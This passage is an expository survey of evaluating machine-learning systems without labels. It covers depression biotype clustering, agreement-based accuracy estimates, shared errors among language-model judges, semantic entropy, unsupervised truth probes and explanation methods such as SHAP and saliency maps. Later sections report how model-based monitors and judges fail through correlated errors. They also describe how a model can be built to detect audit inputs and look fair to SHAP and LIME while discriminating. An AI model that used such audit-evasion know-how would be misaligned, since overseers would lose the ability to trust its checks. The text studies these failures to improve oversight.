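| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25.0% |
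| 3 | 41 | 25 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |

If the biotypes had nothing to do with improvement, differences this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 100,000. A classifier that used brain measurements and biotype together predicted who would improve with about 90% accuracy, compared with 63% for one that used symptoms alone. The combined classifier did about as well on 30 more patients. But all these patients received the stimulation, so the table cannot separate a response to treatment from a tendency to recover anyway. Drysdale and colleagues also urged caution, calling the four biotypes an initial solution and noting that their analysis showed hints of smaller subtypes within them.

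Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 people from two Dutch studies and added tests that the original study had not run. The participants had depression, an anxiety disorder or both, and many had only mild symptoms. At first the results looked even better than the original ones. The two correlations between brain scores and symptom scores were 0.99 and 0.97, and the standard formula put the chance of getting such correlations by accident at less than one in 10,000.

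That formula does not account for how the researchers chose the brain measurements. Dinga and colleagues had followed the original procedure and picked the 150 that best matched the symptoms from more than 37,000. Among so many, some will match by chance. To measure this effect, they shuffled the symptom records so that each person's scan was paired with somebody else's symptoms, then reran the whole procedure, including the choice of measurements. They did this 1,999 times. The shuffled data gave a top correlation at least as high as the real one about 64% of the time.

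They also fitted the scores on nine-tenths of the participants and tested them on the remaining tenth, ten times. The average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07, which is no better than guessing. The procedure had only about 1.3 patients for each variable, while textbooks recommend 10 to 42.

The evidence for the clusters was no stronger. The variance ratio and the silhouette were both highest for three groups. But when Dinga and colleagues clustered data simulated from a single bell-shaped cloud, 45% of the simulations scored at least as high on the variance ratio and 19% scored at least as high on the silhouette. Leaving out one participant dramatically changed the brain scores, and therefore the groups. The original study had also tested the stability of its clusters, but it held the choice of measurements and the weights fixed, and those were the unstable steps.

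These results show that the procedure can produce apparently strong correlations and distinct groups from data that support neither. It is harder to tell whether it did so in the original study. Dinga and colleagues had milder and more varied cases, a different symptom questionnaire and four scanning sites, and they accept that theirs was not a direct replication. They did not retest the response to magnetic stimulation. They also grant that the original biotypes had similar symptoms in patients who were not included in the clustering, which would not have happened without some real link between scans and symptoms.

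The evidence that there are exactly four biotypes is much weaker. Drysdale and colleagues never tested their clusters against the possibility that the patients formed a single continuous group, and Dinga and colleagues thought the published plot looked more like a continuous spread than four groups. A continuous spread could still explain the treatment results if the chance of improvement changes gradually along the two brain scores. In that case, sorting patients into biotypes would make predictions worse. A patient's predicted chance of improvement might drop from 80% to 20% because a slight change in brain scores moved the patient across the border between two biotypes.

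Members of the original team replied to an early version of this criticism in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They conceded that the earlier work had not extensively tested whether the correlations were stable. In their reanalysis of the same 220 patients, the correlations were significant and held up on patients left out of the fitting. The procedure overfitted more as the number of brain measurements grew, but a penalty on large weights markedly reduced the problem. They also found that poor data quality and a more mixed group of patients could weaken the correlations, which may explain part of the Dutch result. This is a good defence of the link between scans and symptoms, but it doesn't show that the patients form distinct clusters, because the link could be just as reliable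 if they varied continuously.

Later studies have not agreed on the number of depression subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a review of this kind of research, lists studies that found two, three and four, and notes that two of them got opposing results on how subtypes relate to symptoms. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported on a study of 1,148 patients that found two subtypes. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* describes a method that picks the number of subtypes automatically and found three in each of two data sets.

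*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six biotypes among 801 people with depression or anxiety. The researchers started from an existing theory of which brain circuits go wrong, which made them less likely to select measurements that matched by chance than if they had searched through tens of thousands. The six groups differed in symptoms, performance on behavioural tests and response to several treatments.

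Studies can find different numbers of groups without contradicting each other, because small groups can sit inside large ones, as the pairs of shops sit inside the towns. But these studies used different patients and brain measurements, so their groups may not nest this way. There is now fairly good evidence, from more than one team and method, that brain scans carry some information about treatment, but the evidence for any particular number of kinds of depression is weak.

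### Groups in the world and groups for a purpose

People disagree about what it means for a number of clusters to be right. On a realist view, some groups exist before anyone looks for them, and a clustering algorithm either finds them or fails. Biological species are the usual example. A vet who knows that an animal is a dog can predict many facts about its anatomy and diseases that weren't used to identify it as a dog. A realist about biotypes similarly expects, for instance, that patients in one biotype share a cause of their illness. If the groups are real, different methods should tend to converge on them as the data improve.

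Others think the question makes no sense unless the clustering has a stated purpose. Xie and colleagues quote an argument by Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon that clustering "should always be studied in the context of its end-use". The statistician Christian Hennig holds that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim, and he wants researchers to state which idea of a cluster they are using. The eight shops fit this view, because the depot firm and the delivery firm want different groups and neither is mistaken.

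Some groupings are still worse than others. Putting the shop at kilometre 0 with the one at 24, and the shop at 1 with the one at 23, would suit neither firm. Somebody could define a distance that makes these shops close, but anyone who read the definition would see that it was contrived. A firm's purpose determines which question to ask, and the answer then depends on the road. Once the delivery firm says that its staff can walk 1.5 km between shops, for example, there is a definite answer to whether they can walk from the shop at kilometre 1 to the one at 3.

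The same is true of biotypes. A clinic deciding whom to treat with magnetic stimulation needs groups, or scores, that predict who will improve. A researcher looking for four separate causes of depression needs four groups with real gaps between them. Both can use the same clusters, but they rely on different claims and so need different evidence.

One way to judge that evidence is the error-statistical account of the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, which holds that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that it has passed severe tests. A severe test is one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. This approach suits unsupervised learning because it doesn't require a label for every output, as long as the claim is specific enough to fail a test.

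By this standard, the peak in the variance ratio at four groups is almost worthless as evidence for four kinds of depression, because the ratio has a peak somewhere even in data with no clusters. The correlation of 0.99 in the Dutch data is no better, since shuffled data usually matched it. The difference in improvement rates is a much more severe test of whether biotypes carry information about who will improve, but it is a poor test of whether they are separate kinds, because two continuous scores could produce the same table.

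Researchers could test that claim more severely by looking at patients near the borders between biotypes. If the biotypes are separate kinds that respond differently, few patients should fall near the borders, and the chance of improvement should jump from one side to the other. If depression varies continuously, many patients should fall there, with intermediate chances of improvement.

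## Estimating accuracy when no right answers are available

Detecting card fraud is simpler than identifying kinds of depression, because every payment either is fraudulent or is not. But a bank may have to decide whether to rely on a detector weeks before it learns which payments were fraudulent. Until then, it has only the detector's outputs, the payments themselves, and perhaps the outputs of other detectors. Several methods estimate accuracy from this information, and each depends on an assumption about the detector's errors.

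### Two explanations for the same payments

Suppose a detector flags every payment made at night. Last year the bank labelled 1,000 payments, of which 200 were made at night and 800 during the day. There were 100 frauds in each group. (Fraud is far rarer in reality, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The detector wrongly flagged the 100 honest night payments and missed the 100 daytime frauds, so its accuracy was 80%. This month 350 of 1,000 payments were made at night, and none of the 1,000 has a label yet.

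Perhaps more customers are shopping at night, and each kind of payment is as risky as before. Then half of the 350 night payments are honest and an eighth of the 650 daytime payments are fraudulent. The detector makes about 256 mistakes, so its accuracy is 74%.

Alternatively, fraud may have become more common while the timing of frauds and honest payments stayed the same. Last year, half of the frauds took place at night, but only an eighth of the honest payments did. At those rates, only a mixture of 600 frauds and 400 honest payments would produce 350 night payments. The detector would then miss 300 frauds and flag 50 honest payments, giving it an accuracy of 65%.

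Both explanations fit the unlabelled payments perfectly. More payments would give the bank a more precise figure for the share made at night, but would not help it choose between 74% and 65%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit is general. Even someone who knows everything about the old labelled data and has unlimited new data without labels can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes how answers depend on inputs there. In the example, this means fixing the chance that a night payment is fraudulent. Statisticians call the change in the first explanation covariate shift and the change in the second label shift. Assuming either one is enough to determine the accuracy, but a method that gives the right figure under one will give the wrong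 figure under the other.

The result also means that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since anyone who knew how answers depend on inputs could build that classifier. But the proof covers every possible classifier and change, and real changes may be milder. Garg and colleagues then proposed a method that often works in practice.

One method uses the confidence that a classifier attaches to each output. Suppose a detector is right about 900 of 1,000 labelled payments. The user finds a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of the outputs exceed, say 0.7. If 820 of 1,000 new outputs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The 900 outputs above the threshold do not have to be the 900 correct ones, because only the totals need to match.

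These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on benchmarks that included corrupted images, newly collected versions of old data sets and unfamiliar subgroups. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls the method "heuristic yet effective" and proposes a separate threshold for each class. That could help with a fraud detector whose confidence is more reliable for one of its two outputs than the other.

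The assumption is that confidence will fall along with accuracy. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary grocery shopping, the detector will stay confident while its accuracy drops, and the estimate will barely change. Garg and colleagues accept that their method, like any other, must fail under some changes in the data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that classifiers tend to become overconfident on data unlike their training data, which makes estimates based on average confidence too high, and that the threshold method can also be substantially biased. A bank can avoid relying on the assumption if it can investigate a few hundred of the new payments, chosen at random.

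### Working out accuracy from agreement

The threshold method needs labelled data from somewhere. Under stronger assumptions, three classifiers can provide an estimate with no labels whatsoever. Suppose each gives a yes/no answer, their errors are independent, and each is as likely to be wrong when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". Call their accuracies p1, p2 and p3. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate for the first pair is

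A12 = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

This becomes simpler if accuracy is measured from the level of guessing. Let q = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that q is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. Substituting p = (1 + q)/2 and multiplying out gives

2A12 − 1 = q1q2.

The other two pairs give q1q3 and q2q3 in the same way. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only q1:

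q1² = (2A12 − 1)(2A13 − 1) / (2A23 − 1).

Suppose the three pairs of classifiers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases. Then q1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so q1 is 0.8 and the first classifier is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two, without using any right answers. Two classifiers would not be enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies.

However, 0.64 also has a negative square root, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. Three classifiers that are usually wrong can agree as often as three that are usually right. The user therefore has to assume that most of the classifiers are better than chance. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) notes the same ambiguity in its method.

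The formula can also mislead when errors are not equally likely in both directions. Suppose 10% of payments are fraudulent, and three detectors each catch a random half of the frauds and never flag an honest payment. Each is 95% accurate. Any two agree on all the honest payments and half the frauds, which is 95% of the total. From this, the formula gives an accuracy of 97.4%, which makes the error rate look about half its true size. The detectors make mistakes independently on frauds, but they make mistakes only on frauds, so across all payments, when one is wrong, another is more likely to be wrong too. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) found that earlier work on agreement had confused these two kinds of independence, and *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) gives a corrected solution for three classifiers.

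Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also showed how to estimate accuracy without assuming symmetric errors. With three detectors there are seven unknown numbers: the share of payments that are fraudulent, and for each detector the share of frauds it catches and the share of honest payments it passes. The detectors' outputs give seven measurements: how often each detector raises an alarm, how strongly each pair varies together, and how strongly all three vary together. These are just enough to solve for the unknowns if errors are independent given the true answer and most detectors are better than chance. The error in the estimate then shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

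Such methods can work well on real data. Platanios and colleagues combined agreement between classifiers with logical rules. For instance, a phrase cannot name both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels it a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. On four data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the measured accuracy.

Shared errors are what break the calculation. Suppose three detectors all give the same wrong answer on 20% of cases, perhaps because they all miss one kind of fraud, and are independently 90% accurate on the rest. Their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Each pair agrees on the whole of the 20%, and on 82% of the remaining cases, where both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore

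0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.856.

All three pairs agree on 85.6% of cases, so q² = 0.712 and the formula gives an accuracy of about 92%. That implies an error rate of 8%, but the detectors are wrong on 28% of cases. A larger sample would only make the bank more certain of the wrong figure. Adding detectors with the same blind spot would not help either, because every pair would still agree at the same rate.

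Disagreement is safer evidence because it requires no assumption that the detectors' errors are independent. If two yes/no detectors disagree on 30% of payments, exactly one of them is wrong about each of those payments, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that their disagreements alone can reveal that at least one grader falls below a required standard.

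### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters how often models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

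Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the pattern, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question would count as sharing an error, but they could not easily explain a correlation this widespread.

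Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, as when an AI judge replaces human graders. The judges graded weaker models too high. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 70 correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 56 questions and give the same wrong answer on about two, so the judge would pass 58 answers. But suppose they both get 15 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on nine of those. They are then both right on 65, and the judge passes 74 answers, although only 70 are correct. Models more accurate than the judge got grades that were too low, because the judge marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

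A panel of several judges might seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

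n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and Kohli's estimate, even with access to the right answers. The people who supplied the right answers disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are really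 minority readings. The 72% figure therefore understates the panel's accuracy, but this disagreement doesn't make the judges' votes more independent.

### Shared errors that show up as contradictions

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much shared error anyone can detect without labels. They gave pairs of models the same claims, some true and some false, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept as true. If the models separately accept fractions p1 and p2 of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

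false agreement = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, both would accept 5%, and the first model would catch none of the false claims that the second accepts.

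Using this formula requires knowing which claims are false. To avoid needing labels, Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement cannot be lower than this, whether or not the models are independent.

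Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. These six contradictions set the floor at 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their answers have the same form as two correct answers, so checking for contradictions cannot distinguish a consistent shared mistake from agreement on the truth.

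Gorbett and colleagues proved that the floor is the highest lower limit available without further assumptions. The matching upper limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim, which is usually too high to be useful. From the outputs alone, we can't rule out that every agreement without a contradiction is a shared error.

They tested 15 open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five data sets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, implications between sentences, and whether film reviews were positive. They obtained each model's classification of a claim in two ways. The first used the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the model's activations, which are the internal numbers a network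 computes while processing text.

Many models were biased towards "Yes", which led to more false agreement. After an adjustment for this bias, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims based on their answers and 9.1% based on one kind of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those in the answers, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25.

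Depending on the data set, the consistency floor detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement between the models' adjusted answers, and between 5% and 77% for probes. The share was lowest for probes trained on both claims in each pair. This training taught them to give opposite answers to opposite claims, so they contradicted themselves less often and the check missed more of their shared errors. A bank that trained its detectors to be consistent with one another would weaken the check in the same way.

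On three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their adjusted answers were false, but the provable lower bound was only 2% to 11%. On the simple facts, fewer than 3% were false. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so these figures may not apply to models that work through a problem first.

Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, it cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of all false agreement was the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how accurate the models are. The accuracy of a second model used as a checker therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

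Gorbett and colleagues also tried an older technique, the Dawid–Skene estimator, which infers error rates from how often models agree, assuming that their errors are independent given the true answer. They used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On film reviews, measured false agreement exceeded this limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models, because the estimator had treated shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

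The floor also depends on someone writing the opposite claims well. If both claims in a pair are true, the models will look wrong when they are right. The floor is also only a total, and doesn't show which of the agreed claims are false. To help find those, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the agreed claims by how close the less certain of the two probes had been to rejecting them. Of the tenth closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. An auditor with time to check only some claims could start with that tenth.

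### Variation in meaning across repeated answers

A single model's answers can also be compared with each other. If someone asks a language model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words, an answer that keeps changing is probably a guess. But the wording can change while the meaning stays the same, as with "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar therefore introduced semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning instead of wording. In 2024 they and Jannik Kossen published a paper in *Nature* that used it to detect language models' errors.

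*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the steps in a recent test. The researchers generated five answers to each question and used another model to group them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. They then computed

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over the groups. Five answers with the same meaning give a score of 0. A split of three, one and one gives about 0.95, and five different meanings give about 1.61, the maximum.

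*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explains that the *Nature* paper concerns arbitrary errors, in which the model gives different wrong answers at different times. Semantic entropy should do badly when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* confirmed this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher semantic entropy on average than right ones, but using it to tell them apart scored only 0.58, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

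Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same weakness in simple agreement between repeated answers. The study used 265,000 answers, 50 per question, that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Accuracy rose with agreement, but only weakly. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. These models are now well behind the best, but an exploratory check on newer Claude models also found overconfidence in the most capable one.

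In the most detailed recent test, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal (one of the inventors of semantic entropy) and colleagues asked two fairly small models the same factual questions in up to 30 different wordings. Some wrong answers became right when the wording changed. Others stayed wrong in every wording, and none of the responses expressed uncertainty. A third group of questions never got a right answer, but some of the responses expressed uncertainty.

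They then tested 14 methods for finding or correcting errors, including several that compare repeated answers. Comparing answers was most useful for correcting errors that a new wording could fix. Seven detectors that measured a model's uncertainty gave their highest average scores to cases where the model had admitted doubt, which is where a user is least likely to need help. When the models could answer "I don't know", few persistent errors remained, but the detectors missed half of those on average, though individual detectors varied widely. Methods that used a model's activations did better on persistent errors than those that used only its words.

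### Searching inside a model for a truth direction

A model might internally represent a statement as false even when it repeats the statement confidently. If so, its activations could reveal errors that its outputs don't. A probe trained on labelled statements can look for evidence of this in the activations, but there are no labels for questions too hard for people to answer. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need labels.

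The method takes a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and a probe gives each a score between 0 and 1 based on the activations. If the probe is tracking truth, the two scores should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Writing a for the score of the "Yes" text and b for the score of the "No" text, training adjusts the probe to minimise

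(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

over many questions. The first term penalises inconsistent scores, and the second penalises a probe that gives both texts 0.5. Nothing in the expression refers to the right answers. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no feature of a question. For example, a probe could track whether the question mentions an animal, scoring the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 if it does, and the reverse if it does not. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, but the probe would answer "yes" both to "Are cats mammals?" and to "Are cats reptiles?"

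The proof shows that such a probe would score perfectly, but it doesn't show that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many runs, the probe had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. Two simpler unsupervised methods failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

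Later results are mixed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports finding a truth signal in small language models without labels, but the method could not determine which end of the scale meant "true". This is the same ambiguity as in the agreement formula, and a few labelled statements would settle it. Gorbett and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search did little better than guessing on models that had only been pretrained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tried a different label-free method on pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing about the idea of a good poem would lead a model to that rule.

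In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on harder data. One dataset contained public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Another dataset contained safe and malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no fully unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at telling the two apart (guessing scores 0.5).

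Some methods performed better than expected on unbalanced data, and combining several probes helped with some distracting features, but no method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had kept labels for the purpose. On a task too hard for people to label, a probe that had learned political leaning would give confident, consistent answers, and its user might not discover the mistake until one of those answers caused serious harm.

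## What an explanation of a trained model does and does not reveal

Someone who cannot check an output against the facts may ask for an explanation instead. When a fraud detector blocks a payment, for example, the explanation might be the payment's distance from the customer's home. How well this supports the decision depends on what the explanation method computes, which is usually much narrower than what people mean by a reason.

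### Five ways to explain one output

Suppose a detector multiplies a payment's amount in thousands of euros by its distance from the customer's home in thousands of kilometres, and flags any payment that scores above 4. A payment of €2,000 made 3,000 km from home scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the detector flags it. Real detectors are far more complicated, but we can work out every explanation of this one by hand.

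The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. Here it is 3 for the amount and 2 for the distance, so an extra €100 would add 0.3 to the score and an extra 100 km would add 0.2. For images, software often displays the gradients of all the pixels as a heat map called a saliency map.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares the score with a baseline and divides the difference among the features. The baseline is usually an average over many payments, but this example uses a single reference payment of €1,000 made 1,000 km from home, with a score of 1. Changing the reference amount to €2,000 raises the score from 1 to 2, and then changing the distance raises it from 2 to 6. In the opposite order, the distance raises the score from 1 to 3 and the amount raises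 it from 3 to 6. SHAP averages the two orders, attributing (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to the amount and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to the distance. These add up to the whole difference of 5.

With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. In the most common version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the payment's own values and the rest come from the baseline data.

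Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed, also uses a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the payment, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the feature:

(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Between the reference payment and the flagged one, the amount's average gradient is 2 and the amount changes by 1, so its attribution is 2. The distance has an average gradient of 1.5 and changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. These attributions match the SHAP values here, but the two methods can differ for other models.

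An anchor is a rule that covers the payment, and most payments it covers get the same output. "At least €2,000 and at least 3,000 km from home" is an anchor with a precision of 100%, because every payment it covers scores 6 or more. Lowering the amount to €1,000 makes the rule cover more payments, but some of them score 4 or less and pass, so the precision falls.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would get a different output, such as the same payment for €1,300, which would score 3.9 and pass. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. Ideally the explanation describes the closest such case, but practical software searches for a close one without guaranteeing that nothing is closer.

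The gradient ranks the amount above the distance, while SHAP and integrated gradients rank the distance above the amount. All three calculations are correct. The gradient describes small changes to this payment, and the other two describe how it differs from the reference payment. Which feature "mattered most" therefore depends on whether the question is about small changes or about the difference from the reference.

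### Faithful, convincing and true

The earlier rule adds two points for a foreign merchant and one for a new device, and flags any payment with three points. Suppose a customer on holiday in Lisbon pays for dinner with a phone she bought last week, and the rule flags the payment. The explanation is "foreign merchant, two points; new device, one point". It is faithful because it contains the entire calculation. A bank clerk might well find it convincing, but the output is false because the payment is honest.

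An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. A method that learns to imitate human explanations can produce highly plausible ones, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is correct.

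Evidence for faithfulness, persuasiveness or truth is not automatically evidence for the others. A clerk who knows about the customer's holiday could use the faithful explanation to spot the mistake, but the fact about the holiday would come from the clerk, not the explanation.

Faithfulness is also hard to test when the model is too complicated to follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks and models. A short explanation also can't be faithful to the whole of a complex model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, because if a short program reproduced every output, the model itself would be that simple. Explaining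 one output at a time avoids this limit, but the explanation may reveal little about other outputs.

### Early evidence that explanations can mislead

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and comparing the saliency maps before and after.

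Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions stopped matching the originals almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were random.

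In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could memorise the training images but only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A viewer could easily mistake this for evidence of sensible reasoning.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, giving clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so the original result depended partly on the images. Passing is only weak evidence that a method's maps are accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still describe them badly.

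In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with random ones using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, the features from random models got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that the features reflect something the model learned.

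A dishonest developer can also design a model so that its explanations look innocent. SHAP mixes feature values from different people, so it may test a lending model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but follows a fair rule whenever a combination looks artificial. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to make an unfair model look fair. They did the same with LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of a case.

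Similar failures are possible in principle without any intent to deceive. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every point in the data. The model's outputs on artificial combinations of feature values cancel the feature's effect in the SHAP calculation. The paper also proves that if an analyst shuffles each column of the data separately and then calculates SHAP values for the shuffled rows, a near-zero average justifies dropping the feature.

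### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same output. One described a loan refusal for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and another indicated that it had counted against refusal.

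Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels. They also showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with such methods and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

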